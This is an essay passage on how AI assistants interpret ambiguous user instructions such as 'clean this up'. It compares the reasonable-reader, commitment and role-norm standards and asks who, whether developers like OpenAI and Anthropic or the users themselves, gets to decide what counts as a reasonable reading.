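A reasonable reader usually understands people who use words in the ordinary way. Someone who writes "redd this up", or who uses "clean" as lawyers do, is more likely to get a reply that is reasonable but wrong. Judging replies by what a reasonable reader would understand also makes each of these failures look like the user's fault for not writing more clearly.

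The obvious remedy is to let the reasonable reader know more about the user. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of users mean "remove the tracked changes" when they ask an assistant to clean something up. Suppose also that all of them would have corrected the assistant the last time it fixed their spelling instead, while only one in a hundred other users would have made that correction by some slip. After a single correction, the probability that a user belongs to the 5% is:

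$$\frac{0.05\times 1}{0.05\times 1+0.95\times 0.01}\approx 0.84$$

One remembered correction is therefore enough to reverse the reading. But the assistant is then interpreting "clean up" by what *this* user means, rather than by what the public would understand. Making the standard fairer to people who speak unusually brings it closer to a standard of individual intention.

The commitment standard, which holds users to what they openly asked for, works worst for people who write carelessly. A user who types "delete the old drafts", forgetting that one contains the only copy of their tenancy dates, has still openly asked for the deletion, so an assistant that applied only this standard would go ahead. For this reason, OpenAI asks GPT to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, and to check before doing something the user might not endorse on reflection.

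Role norms give little guidance when the role is new. People have long had secretaries, editors, lawyers and friends, and know roughly what to expect of each. Given the letter to the landlady, a secretary might correct it and send it, an editor would mark the changes, a lawyer would ask about the tenancy agreement, and a friend might suggest sleeping on it. A general assistant does some of the work of all four, and no tradition settles which it should resemble when someone writes "clean this up". Developers therefore have to decide which profession the assistant should follow before they can ask what a good professional would do.

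### Who decides what is reasonable

When Zehmer and Lucy disagreed about the farm, a court decided what a reasonable person would have thought. The judges had no stake in the sale, they published their reasons, and Lucy had been able to appeal to them after losing in a lower court.

A user has nothing like this. By OpenAI's own account, as reported by Newsroom America, OpenAI writes the *Model Spec*, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. So the company that decides what counts as a reasonable reading also builds the model that does the reading and sells its services. Constantin notes that OpenAI has invited the public to say where they disagree with the balance it has struck, but OpenAI decides what to do with the answers.

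OpenAI acknowledges a larger version of this problem in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which says that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Deciding how a model should interpret "clean this up" is a much smaller power, but it applies to a vast number of messages. It is also harder to notice than a refusal, because users may never learn that the model could have read their request differently.

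Publishing the rules helps only if the people affected can use them. Anthropic wrote its constitution with Claude as the primary audience. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, argues that if Anthropic considers the document inaccessible to users and the public, it should have produced a version suited to their needs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate the standards for its role. That would include the landlady, who has an interest in how assistants write to her but no say in the conversations that produce those messages. Nobody has yet shown how to run such a negotiation for a product with a billion users.

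The simplest check on the developer's power is to let the user write, "No, I meant the spelling," and have the assistant accept the correction. OpenAI's chain of command partly provides for this without mentioning intention, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person. But to recognize that it should also restore the original sentences, the assistant has to treat the user as the authority on what the first message meant, even if its own reading was reasonable.
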